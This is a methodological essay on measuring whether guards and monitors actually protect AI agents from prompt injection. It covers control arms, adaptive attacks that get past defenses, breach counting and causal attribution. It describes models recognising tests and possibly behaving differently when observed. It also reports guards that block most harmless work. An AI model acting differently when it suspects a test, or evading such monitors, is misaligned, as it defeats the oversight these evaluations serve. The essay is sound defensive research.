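A guard that can't recognize attacks could thus stop almost a fifth of them if the agent does not try again. The dummy should send the same messages as the real guard and give the same answer each time the agent repeats a call. If its answers vary, an agent that keeps trying will soon get a blocked call past the dummy, which would make the real guard look better at recognizing attacks than it is.

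With all three controls, the total effect splits into parts:

**off − guarded = (off − log-only) + (log-only − dummy) + (dummy − guarded)**

Each term is the breach rate in that arm. The first bracket is the effect of having the guard present, the second is the effect of blocking calls at random, and the third is the effect of choosing which calls to block. Any of these effects can be negative. A guard whose prompt text confuses the agent could raise the breach rate in log-only mode and still lower it overall.

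*StepGuard* and *RAIL Guard* have no dummy arm, but the rates of completed work hint at whether random blocking could explain the results. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks without a guard and 90.7% with StepGuard. Random blocking that stopped nearly all attacks would have ruined many of those tasks, so it is a poor explanation for the result. On AgentHarm, completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, so a dummy arm would have been informative. ShieldAgent-THU had the lowest malicious score there, 1.3, but its agent completed only 18.7% of the harmless tasks, and a guard that blocked almost everything would get a similar result.

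### When one arm looks like a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. It measured their success by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors.

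If agents in both arms are equally aware of being tested, the breach rate may fall in both, leaving the guard less to prevent. Unequal awareness is worse because it biases the comparison. An unguarded agent that finds an exposed password file and no permission checks may suspect a trap. In the guarded arm, a stream of odd block messages could reveal the test. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

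The evidence on how much awareness changes behavior is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-relevant behavior. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. These results are compatible, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and deployment in every model it studied. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

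Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss cases. A better check is to take transcripts from both arms, cut them off before the first block, and have a model rate how much each looks like a test. The software from Li and colleagues can produce these ratings for any evaluation built with Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework. In their data, which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, but this is not a problem when the same agent produced both sets. A clear gap between the arms would suggest that more than the guard has changed. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that only the guard has changed, because the ratings measure whether a model can recognize a test, not whether it acts differently as a result.

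Evaluators can also avoid the most obvious clues. A system prompt that announces "safety checks disabled" in one arm is a bad idea even if it is true.

### The same attack or the best attack

The checklist requires the same attack text in both arms, but a real attacker who meets a guard will try something else. If evaluators write attacks against the unguarded agent and run the most successful ones in both arms, the guard will look better than it would against a determined attacker, because nobody has adapted the attacks to it. Attacks tuned against the guarded agent can understate the guard's effect, because they may be roundabout or vague to get past the guard and so do worse than a blunt attack when there is no guard.

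Let *U* be the breach rate of an attack without the guard and *G* its breach rate with the guard. Let *u* be the best attack found for the unguarded agent and *g* the best one found for the guarded agent. Then

**U(g) − G(g) ≤ U(u) − G(g) ≤ U(u) − G(u)**

The middle expression compares the best attack for each arm. The outer expressions each use one attack in both arms, *g* on the left and *u* on the right. The inequality holds because *u* succeeds at least as often as *g* without the guard, and *g* succeeds at least as often as *u* with it. Evaluators can ensure this by running both attacks in both arms, picking the more successful one for each arm, and then measuring the rates on fresh runs. The best-attack result will then lie between the two same-attack results, apart from chance variation.

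Running the same attack in both arms is the cleaner experiment, and it shows what the guard does to that attack. To measure how much the guard helps against an attacker who adapts, evaluators can compare the best attack for each arm. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a defense trained into the model, treats these as separate questions and limits its claims to fixed attacks. *StepGuard* did not test adaptive attackers either, so its drop from 25.1% to 1.2% compares the same attacks with and without the guard.

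Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. Ma and colleagues tuned attacks separately against each defended agent, using ten defenses and five models. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the tuned ones succeed. Five defenses kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero with that model, but tuned attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls according to the user's request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern with a small Qwen model, where defenses that stopped most fixed attacks let up to 50.0% of adaptive ones succeed.

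These figures come from guarded agents, so measuring a guard's effect also requires the success rate of equally well-tuned attacks without the guard. That rate can be high. Attacks on the undefended Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, succeeded 81% of the time. A guard that fails 28% of the time could still prevent most breaches on such an agent.

Large public competitions are another way to search for attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes one in which participants made about two million attempts against agents built on models from ten laboratories, and broke every agent. Only 15% to 50% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, also worked on other models. Adding a guard may change which attacks work less than switching models does, but these figures are still a reason to search separately in each arm.

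A failed search for attacks is hard to interpret. The attack software used for *RAISED* could not improve its attacks because it had no successes to learn from, and the study did not count this as evidence of robustness. According to Toyoda and colleagues, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attacked Progent with a single template, and Progent withstood it. Together with the result from Ma and colleagues, this is encouraging, but a single template is a narrow search. The same study notes that the field has no standard adaptive test for defenses of this kind.

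Evaluators can first run a fixed set of attacks in both arms, then tune new attacks separately for each. Attack writers should get the same number of tries and the same feedback in both arms. If they get 20 tries against the guarded agent and 200 against the unguarded one, the guard has had an easier test.

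## What to count: attempts, blocks, breaches and lost work

Two evaluators can report very different results from the same log of matched arms if one counts tool calls and the other counts episodes. The gap grows when an agent retries blocked calls, because each retry adds another block to the log. Neither count measures the legitimate work that a guard prevents, so evaluators also have to count the tasks the agent completes in each arm.

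### One log, several headlines

Suppose the guard in the invented example logged 310 blocks across 90 of the 200 guarded episodes. An evaluator could report any of the following.

| Unit | Invented example | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 310 blocks | Guard blocks 310 attacks |
| Episode with a block | 90 of 200 | Guard steps in on 45% of attacks |
| Episode with a breach | 12 of 200, against 60 of 200 without the guard | Guard cuts breaches by 80% |
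| Agent with any breach | 1 of 1 in both arms | Guard fails to secure the agent |

All the counts are correct, but only the comparison of breached episodes measures what the guard changed. There were 310 blocks because the agents retried, averaging 3.4 blocks in each episode that had any. The guard can't have stopped 310 attacks, since there were only 200 and just 60 of them succeeded without it.

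Counting the 90 episodes instead of the 310 blocks removes the retries, but 90 is still almost twice the reduction in breaches, which was 48. In some of the 90 episodes, the attack would have failed anyway, for example because the agent had the wrong address. In others, the guard may have blocked a legitimate call, or the agent may have caused the breach another way after the block. Blocks are counted the same way in all these cases.

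A count of individual actions is useful when each one does damage. If a hijacked agent makes three fraudulent payments in one episode, the victim loses money three times, but a count of breached episodes records only one breach. Evaluators can report how often forbidden effects occurred in each arm, but not infer from this how many attacks the guard defeated, because a single attack can lead to many actions and one persistent agent can account for much of the total.

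Rates per tool call can also mislead because the guard changes the denominator. Retries add calls to the guarded arm, so its breach rate per call can fall even if the guard prevents no breaches. Breaches per episode don't have this problem because evaluators choose the number of episodes in advance.

If each scenario runs once per arm, as in the invented example, counting scenarios gives the same total as counting episodes. If scenarios run more than once, an evaluation may count a scenario as broken when any of its episodes ends in a breach. This makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but the result depends on the number of runs, so both arms need the same number of runs per scenario.

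### 62,000 breaches in 1.8 million attempts

A large public competition in 2025 shows how much the unit can matter. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and that over 60,000 of these attacks led to policy violations. Gray Swan's account (Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*) and a press report (The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*) both give a figure above 62,000.

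About 3.4% of attempts therefore succeeded, and Croft gives rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for the individual models. But participants broke all 22 agents, so the rate per agent was 100%. The organizers then collected especially effective attacks from the same competition into a benchmark, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success rates near 100% on it for every agent tested.

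Simple arithmetic connects the rate per attempt to the rate per agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With *p* at 3.4%, the chance of at least one breach is 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100. This roughly fits the paper's finding that nearly all agents violated most of their policies within 10 to 100 queries. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and reuse what works. Croft reports that attacks designed for one model often worked on others, so there are far fewer separate weaknesses than the 62,000 breaches.

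The total also mixes serious and trivial violations. Participants could win by making an agent leak passwords or commit fraud, or by persuading one to discuss whether cereal is a soup, which broke a rule against going off topic. A guard that stopped only off-topic conversations would lower the total without making anyone much safer. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting each type of violation separately.

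Definitions can also change between tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition with 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted as a success only if it also stayed hidden from the user. This stricter definition could lower the success rate even if the agents were no safer.

Averages over scenarios hide differences too. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran a baseline attacker against a baseline defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% of the time in five, and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three with no successes at all. The overall rate must lie between 30% and 50%, which describes most of the scenarios poorly. A guard could lower that rate a lot by working well only in the seven scenarios where attacks succeeded most often. Breach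 rates for each scenario in both arms would show this.

### An attempt is not an effect

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) discusses an agent that responds to security incidents and needs approval before it applies a fix. If the agent requests the fix without approval and a monitor blocks the request, the attempt should be recorded even though the fix was never applied. The paper therefore separates the record of requests from the sequence of completed effects.

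The monitor's design can also inflate the number of blocks. Suppose a monitor forbids unapproved requests and blocks everything after the first violation. If the agent requests a fix before it is approved, the monitor will reject that request and all later ones, including valid requests such as the same fix after approval. Ferrando points out that these later rejections are not evidence that the requests were unsafe. A second monitor could judge each request by the approvals and effects so far, and allow the fix once it is approved. Both monitors would prevent the unapproved fix, but the first would log more blocks and leave the incident unresolved.

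The order of events also matters. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests guards that compare tool calls with a written policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers. It counts an attack as successful if at least one violating call runs before any block. If an agent transfers $600 and the guard then blocks a second transfer, the attack has succeeded because the first transfer went through. An evaluator who counted every episode with a block as a stopped attack would misclassify this one.

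Taken literally, the definition leaves out violations that happen after the first block. This matters little in this test because the guards judged fixed lists of recorded calls, so the agent couldn't react to a block. In live episodes the agent can react, so evaluators should also count breaches that happen after the first block.

Shang and colleagues also show that counting calls and counting episodes can lead to different conclusions about the same guard. They measure the share of violating calls that a guard flags and the share of attacked episodes in which a violating call runs. The table compares three versions of a guard built on Qwen3-14B.

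| Version | Violating calls flagged | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, "decomposed" prompt | 84.53% | 16.07% |
| Untrained, "fused" prompt | 96.67% | 19.63% |
| Trained, "fused" prompt | 96.84% | 8.22% |

A flag did not always stop a call, because only a verdict of "block" did so in this test, and the untrained guard often marked violations for verification instead. The guard flagged a clearly larger share of calls with the fused prompt than with the decomposed one, yet attacks succeeded more often with the fused prompt. Training added almost nothing to the share of calls flagged but more than halved the attack success rate.

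The 8.22% is closer to the share of bad episodes that the guard misses than to a forecast of breaches in real use. With no guard and no policy in its prompt, the agent broke the policy in 98.5% of attacked episodes, largely because the test set consisted of cases in which its recorded calls had broken it.

The false alarm rate also depends on the unit. Shang and colleagues ran the trained guard on recordings from another benchmark, with about 15 calls each, and in two thirds of the harmless recordings it wrongly blocked at least one call. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 7% per call would be enough to cause this, since 1 − 0.93¹⁵ is about 66%. The two thirds is a rough figure because there were only 18 harmless recordings, but a guard with a low false alarm rate per call can still disrupt most long tasks.

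### Interventions and harm

Tests of guards for robots can also show the gap between a guard's decisions and their consequences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guards on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. They took 300 unsafe instructions, such as one to start a fire, and used five attack methods to disguise or strengthen them.

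The bypass rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the guard never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome happens in the simulator. The table gives averages over the five attack methods for some of the guards.

| Guard | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec | 80.47% | 35.55% |
| RoboGuard | 82.05% | 23.85% |
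| Llama Guard 3 Vision (text only, checks the plan) | 44.42% | 21.18% |
| MADRA | 22.08% | 13.41% |
| RoboSafe | 7.24% | 5.75% |

The number of interventions can overstate a guard's benefit. RoboSafe intervened in about 93% of attacked episodes but lowered the rate of harm by only 42 percentage points. Without a guard, harm occurred in fewer than half of the episodes, presumably because the model refused some instructions and the robot failed at others.

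The intervention rate can also understate a guard's benefit. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes, yet harm fell by 24 points. It has the highest bypass rate in the table, but its hazard rate is close to Llama Guard's. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, in which the guard sends a rejected plan back and the model writes a safer one. This explanation works only if they counted some successfully replanned episodes as bypassed, because the guard has to intervene to trigger a new plan.

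Some interventions come too late to prevent harm. Under one attack method, RoboSafe failed to intervene in 4.01% of episodes, but harm occurred in 4.35%, so at least one harmful outcome must have occurred in an episode where RoboSafe did intervene. The gap is probably a single episode. It could have arisen because RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, and the robot may already have done the harmful part by the time RoboSafe intervenes.

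### Harmless tasks in both arms

There would be no breaches if a guard blocked every call, or if the agent stopped calling tools for some other reason. Evaluators therefore also need to run harmless tasks in both arms and compare how many the agent completes. They need the unguarded arm for this because agents fail some tasks even without interference.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, ran all 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo with each of five defenses in place and again with it removed, using the same agent and code and no attacks. The defenses rely on a language model to write their rules or judge the calls. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 in that role, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

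| Defense | Tasks completed without it | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0.0 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 92.4% | 89.0% | −3.4 |
| Permission Assistant | 85.6% | 74.2% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | 86.6% | 64.9% | −21.6 |
| AC4A | 85.6% | 50.5% | −35.1 |

Progent updates its rules as results come in, while AC4A has the model write its access policy once, before the agent starts. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that policy, the loss grew to 46.4 points. Each task is worth about one point, so a difference of three or four points could easily be chance, but the losses with CaMeL and AC4A are much larger. Some rows use different agents, so comparing each defense with its own control is more reliable than comparing defenses with each other.

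Counting correct decisions would have made the lost work look smaller, because one refused call can ruin a task. Sharma and colleagues also presented each defense with the calls that the tasks required. AC4A allowed 71.5% of the required calls in an average task, but it allowed all of them in only 47 of 92 tasks, or 51%. This count excludes five tasks that AgentDojo's checks treat as complete before the agent has done anything.

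Replaying required calls is no substitute for running the agent. Progent allowed every required call in only 70 of the 92 tasks, but it caused no net loss of completed tasks in the live runs. Perhaps the agent found other ways to get the same result.

*Ajar* is mainly meant to examine a defense without depending on the agent's behavior. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment, while injected text tells it to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both requests use the same tool. If the agent ignores the injected text, the attack fails without showing whether the defense would have allowed the redirect.

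Sharma and colleagues therefore replay the correct steps of a task and ask the defense about calls the task doesn't need. They score the answers as

**leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls tested**

A reversible look at the user's own data has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action involving money or another person has a weight of 27. Leakage includes calls that no attack in the benchmark tries to cause, so it isn't a breach rate. Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, 10.3% and 11.1%, but Progent didn't reduce task completion and AC4A reduced it by 35 points. Someone who looked only at what the two defenses allow would have no reason to expect that difference.

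### Work lost during attacks

Some work is lost only when there is an attack, so harmless tasks don't measure all of it. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tests guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, running each once without an attack and once with each of two fixed attacks. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which makes the model under test. The model's fast mode classifies a text in one pass, and its slower mode writes out an answer.

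| Guard | Successful attacks (of 64) | Harmless tasks completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| Fast mode | 4 | 13 |
| Slower mode | 2 | 22 |

The slower mode was better on both counts. A third guard, which searched for fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks. But with this guard the agent completed the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked episodes, compared with 42 without a guard. Stopping every attack is also weak evidence of protection here, because a pattern only has to match two attack texts to do it.

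In another experiment, Mayoral-Vilches placed an attack in a document that also contained three facts the user had asked for. The agent wrote one response, and the evaluation recorded any further tool requests without executing them. For a larger model from the same company, a guard reduced the cases with such requests from 11 of 165 to 3. It also reduced complete answers from 154 to 17, because blocking the document removed the facts along with the attack.

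On 70 documents without a live attack, the same model completed the task on 69 with the guard and 69 without it. An evaluator who tested only these documents would have concluded that the guard caused no lost work. Some companies may be willing to lose the answer when a document contains an attack, but they need to know how often that happens before they can decide.

The guard can also reduce completed work without preventing anything. The original Qwen3.5-4B model, on which the company built its smaller one, made no further tool requests and gave a complete answer in all 165 attacked cases. Adding a guard lowered the number of complete answers to 144.

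A useful combined measure is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent completes the user's task and the attacker fails. An agent that does nothing scores zero. In the AgentDojo test, the unguarded Qwen model completed the user's task in 43 of 64 attacked episodes, but in 8 of those it also did what the attacker wanted, so its score was 35 of 64.

### Guards that block almost everything or nothing

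In an August 2026 forum post, a developer described a monitor that blocked 50.0% of harmful agent sessions and 48.8% of matching harmless ones. The monitor therefore barely distinguishes the two, which the catch rate alone would not show. The developer has a business in the field, so these self-reported figures need independent confirmation, although they are hardly flattering to the product.

The cause was a set of rules about single actions, such as using administrator rights or writing to system folders, which ordinary maintenance also requires. One rule fired in 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones. When the developer demoted these rules, the monitor blocked only 4.7% of the harmless sessions, but also only 9.1% of the harmful ones. The remaining blocks were somewhat better targeted, with nearly two harmful sessions for every harmless one, but the developer doesn't consider the change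 an improvement.

RoboSafe has a similar problem. It had the lowest hazard rate in the robot study, but Wang and colleagues found that it also intervened on 91% of safe instructions. The robot completed 11.33% of safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 64.77% without a guard.

If the dummy guard from the previous section stopped 91% of episodes at random, and stopped episodes never led to harm, the hazard rate would fall from 47.74% to about 4.3%. RoboSafe's was 5.75%. The comparison is rough, because the safe and unsafe instructions were different tasks and RoboSafe can propose a correction instead of stopping the robot. But RoboSafe's low hazard rate is not good evidence that it can recognize danger.

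The forum post also describes a mechanism with the opposite fault. It was supposed to add up an agent's risk over many sessions, so that an attacker couldn't avoid detection by spreading an attack out. All 24 of its unit tests passed. But each session could contribute at most 0.20, and only half of that carried over, so the inherited risk never exceeded 0.10. Catching an attacker who stayed just below the alarm threshold required an inherited risk of 0.12. The unit tests checked the sums, which were correct, but none checked whether the total could reach the threshold.

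On its own, this mechanism would have had a perfect record on harmless tasks because it could never block anything. The developer found the fault by writing another test that tried to defeat the mechanism.

### What a lost task is worth

Some studies combine safety and lost work into a single score. Wang and colleagues rank their guards by the average of five measures covering safety, usefulness and speed. A version of Llama Guard ranks first, although it lets harm occur in 20.10% of attacked episodes, and RoboSafe ranks last. Shang and colleagues plot the fall in successful attacks minus the rise in wrongly blocked harmless episodes, so one prevented attack counts as much as one disrupted task. Few companies would choose these weights for their own agents.

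The right balance depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let *a* be the share of tasks that come under attack, *P* the number of breaches the guard prevents per attacked task, and *T* the number of harmless tasks lost per harmless task run. If a breach costs *B* and a lost task costs *L*, the guard is worth having when

**a × P × B > (1 − a) × T × L**

This leaves out delays and the work lost during attacks. For the fast guard that Mayoral-Vilches tested, *P* is 12/64 and *T* is 10/32. If one task in 1,000 comes under attack, a breach has to do about 1,700 times as much harm as a lost task before the guard is worth using. For the slower guard, *P* is 14/64 and *T* is 1/32, so at the same attack rate a breach has to do about 140 times as much harm. The second figure depends on a single lost task, so a few more runs could change it considerably. Either guard could be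 worth using if a breach would leak a customer database, but not if it would only add an unwanted calendar entry.

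## When one may say that the guard stopped a particular attack

In the invented example, the breach rate dropped by 24 percentage points when the guard was on. The evaluators measured that drop by comparing two sets of runs, both of which they observed. A blocked call in the guard's log is not enough to show that the guard stopped that particular attack, because nobody observed how that run would have ended without the guard.

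*AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, makes claims about what its guard prevented in single runs. Three reviewers judged the guard's effect in 300 runs on 100 tasks. They counted a run as a safety gain if the guard prevented an abnormal action that the agent took without it. The reviewers mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could agree on what two transcripts contain and still be wrong about what the guard changed. Suppose an agent takes the abnormal action in half of its runs, with or without the guard. If each guarded run is paired with an unguarded one, the action will appear only in the unguarded run in a quarter of pairs, so a useless guard will seem to have helped. A log entry from the guard makes the "safety gain" label more credible but doesn't prove it.

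### Four premises

The claim that a guard stopped a particular attack rests on four premises:

1. The agent made a forbidden call.
2. The guard blocked the call.
3. Without the block, the forbidden effect would have followed.
4. Nothing else would have stopped it.

A good log can establish the first two. The other two amount to the legal but-for test. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this test as whether a harm would have occurred without the action in question. For a guard, the outcome is the absence of harm, so the test is whether the episode would have stayed free of harm without the block.

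Whether the guard stopped a particular attack depends on which alternative without the guard one compares it with. On the standard reading, the past stays as it was until just before the event. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the same encyclopedia, traces this reading to the philosopher David Lewis. The alternative is therefore the same episode up to the moment of the block, in which the agent has read the same files and formed the same plan. A fresh run without the guard is not a substitute, because the agent might never make the forbidden call in that run.

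Some blocked calls would have done nothing anyway. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that enforces a policy written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. On one benchmark, the guard blocked 1,702 calls across two guarded arms. A replay of the unguarded episodes showed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 episodes, that ran and changed something. These counts are not directly comparable, because the count of blocks pools two arms and may include repeated attempts at the same call, while the replay count is a minimum. But there were about fifty times as many blocks as forbidden calls found in the replay, so it is unlikely that every block prevented a forbidden effect.

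The gap between attempted violations and those that take effect can mislead in the same way. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, under one type of stress test, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases and the violation took effect in 41%. The paper attributes the difference to enforcement by the environment. However, the 41-point gap is the rate of prevented breaches only if every suppressed attempt would otherwise have worked, which can't be determined from the two rates alone.

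Without the guard, the agent might also have changed course before the attack succeeded. This matters when the forbidden effect comes some time after the call or takes several calls. Suppose an agent schedules a payment to an attacker for midnight and the guard blocks the scheduling. Without the block, the agent might have noticed the unfamiliar account number a step later and cancelled the payment. An agent cannot take back a web request that carries a secret, because the secret has leaked once the program sends the request.

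Finally, a blocked agent can succeed later by another route, for instance on one of the retries that *OSGuard* allows. If it then sends the secret with a different tool, the attacker gets the secret even though all four premises can be true of the blocked call. The premises therefore show only that the guard stopped the call. To claim that it stopped the attack, evaluators also have to check that the episode ended without a breach. In the invented example, 84 of the 90 episodes with a block were clean, and the other 6 ended in a breach.

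### A second guard behind the first

The premise that nothing else would have stopped the call fails when a second guard backs up the first. Philosophers call this problem preemption. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while a backup waits to do it if the assassin doesn't. The victim would have died either way, yet most people would say the assassin caused the death.

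Hitchcock describes the case with simple equations, which work for guards too. Let *F* be 1 if the first guard blocks the call, *S* be 1 if the second guard blocks it, and *C* be 1 if something stops the call:

**F = 1**
**S = not F**
**C = F or S**

To find out what would have happened without the first guard, we set *F* to 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. Then *S* becomes 1, and *C* is still 1. The first guard blocked the call, and the second never had to act, but the first guard did not prevent a breach, because there would have been none without it.

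Courts handle preemption by looking at the process that produced the outcome. If someone swallows a lethal poison but dies of a wound before the poison takes effect, the wound is the cause of death. Evaluators can likewise use their logs to report which guard stopped the call. But this doesn't show what would happen if a company removed that guard.

Two guards can also check a call at the same time and both deny it. This is overdetermination, and the standard legal example is two huntsmen who shoot the same person at the same moment. *Overdetermining Causes*, a philosophical article, uses the example of two rocks that hit a window together, where the window would still have shattered without one of them. Under the but-for test, neither guard individually stopped the call, although it would have gone through if both guards had been absent.

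Some legal theorists therefore use a weaker test, in which a cause only has to be a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Each guard passes, because its denial would have stopped the call without the other guard. *Overdetermining Causes* asks whether each rock is a cause or only the two together. Evaluators can avoid that dispute by writing that both guards denied the call and that either denial would have been enough. The designers may have wanted this redundancy.

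### How many clean episodes were due to the guard

Even when evaluators can't tell whether the guard stopped a particular attack, they can compare the two arms to put limits on how many of the clean guarded episodes it can account for. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. For a guard, this is the probability that a clean guarded episode would have ended in a breach without the guard. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how to calculate the narrowest possible bounds on it from experimental data.

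In the invented example, 188 of the 200 guarded episodes were clean. Imagine that each guarded episode has a twin in which the guard is absent. There are four possible combinations:

| | Twin without guard: breach | Twin without guard: clean |
|---|---|---|
| **With guard: clean** | Prevented breach (*p*) | Clean either way |
| **With guard: breach** | Breach either way (*b*) | Breach caused by the guard (*c*) |

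The unguarded arm had 60 breaches, so about 60 of the twins should end in a breach. The guarded arm had 12. This gives two equations:

**p + b = 60**
**b + c = 12**

Subtracting the second from the first gives *p* − *c* = 48, or

**p = 48 + c**

The guard caused between 0 and 12 breaches, since there were 12 guarded breaches. It therefore prevented between 48 and 60 breaches, which is 26% to 32% of the 188 clean episodes.

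With *u* as the unguarded breach rate and *g* as the guarded one, the general formula for a guard that lowers the breach rate is

**(u − g) / (1 − g) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(u, 1 − g) / (1 − g)**

The guard's 80% relative reduction is compatible with this range because the 80% is a share of the expected breaches, while the 26% to 32% is a share of the clean episodes, most of which would have been clean anyway. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubled risk as enough to hold an exposure responsible for a harm, but clean episodes were only 1.34 times as common with the guard as without it. Because the upper bound is 32%, an evaluator who credits the guard for a randomly chosen clean episode will usually be wrong.

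### Using the record of blocks

Evaluators can narrow the range if they know in which episodes the guard acted. In the invented example, 110 guarded episodes had no block, and 6 of them ended in a breach. If the guard changes nothing in episodes where it doesn't block, these 110 would have ended the same way without it, with 6 breaches and 104 clean runs. The other 54 of the 60 expected breaches would then have to belong to the 90 episodes with a block.

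The same subtraction works for those 90 episodes. The guarded arm had 6 breaches among them, so

**p + b = 54**
**b + c = 6**
**p = 48 + c**

Now *c* is at most 6, and the guard prevented 48 to 54 breaches, which is 57% to 64% of the 84 clean episodes with a block. Any one of these episodes was therefore probably a prevented breach, but 30 to 36 of them would have been clean anyway.

These results assume that the unguarded breach rate is a fair guide to what would have happened in the guarded runs without the guard. That is reasonable if the evaluators matched the arms and decided themselves which runs got the guard. The calculation also treats the counts as exact. With real data, sampling error would widen the range.

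The assumption that a guard has no effect on an episode in which it blocks nothing is less certain. It fails if the guard adds text to the prompt, delays the agent or hides tools. It also requires the imagined episode without the guard to have the same random choices as the real one until the first block. If the agent made its random choices afresh, an episode without a block could end differently even if the guard had no influence.

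Running an arm with the guard in log-only mode partly tests the assumption. If the assumption holds, that arm should have about 54 breaches among the episodes in which the guard would have blocked something, and about 6 among the others. If the numbers are very different, the guard probably affects the agent in other ways.

If we also assume that the guard never causes a breach, then *c* is zero, the range shrinks to a single number, and the guard prevented exactly 48 breaches. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It can fail because a guard that wrongly blocks a safe call may push the agent towards a riskier tool. It can also fail by chance: if the agent makes fresh random choices after the point of the block, the twin may avoid a breach that the guarded run suffered, even though the guard did nothing wrong.

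Evaluators can also narrow the bounds by using what they know about the scenarios. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from additional measurements of the cases. In an agent evaluation, evaluators could calculate the bounds separately for each type of attack and add them up. If the guarded arm has no breaches of some type, the guard can't have caused any of that type, so the number it prevented is known exactly. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds with partial knowledge of which variables influence which. Neither method can identify the individual episodes in which the guard prevented a breach.

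### Replaying an episode from the block

To get closer to a single case, evaluators can run the alternative:

1. Restore the episode, in a sealed copy, to the moment just before the first block.
2. Switch the guard off and let the call through.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether a breach occurs.
4. Repeat the continuation many times from the same point, and report the share that ends in a breach.

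*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar method to study ordinary mistakes by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. The software returns a failed run to an earlier step by re-executing every recorded action and checking that each result matches the record byte for byte. It then replaces one action and has the same agent continue from there five times. The study also replays the agent's original action five times and subtracts the success rate of those runs, so that a lucky second try does not count as a repair.

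Testing a guard requires a similar comparison. One set of continuations starts with the call going through, and the other starts with the call blocked. The second set is needed because a blocked agent may still find another route. The difference between the two breach rates is the guard's effect from that point on.

One continuation of each kind is not enough. Before their main experiment, Canale and Soulis restarted 143 runs five times each to find the stable ones. They kept a failed run only if the agent succeeded in at most one restart, and a successful run only if it succeeded in at least four. This ruled out 24 of 65 successful runs and 16 of 78 failed runs, even though the agents had already failed those tasks repeatedly. Each restart began before the first irreversible action, when much could still change. A replay from a block often has less left to vary, but evaluators won't know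 how much until they repeat it.

The restoration point also matters. If evaluators go back further than the blocked call, the agent decides again and may not make the call at all. The result would then mix the effect of the block with the chance that the agent attacks. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a related problem in tracing an agent's failure to one of its steps. Redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, so even an irrelevant step can seem to affect the outcome.

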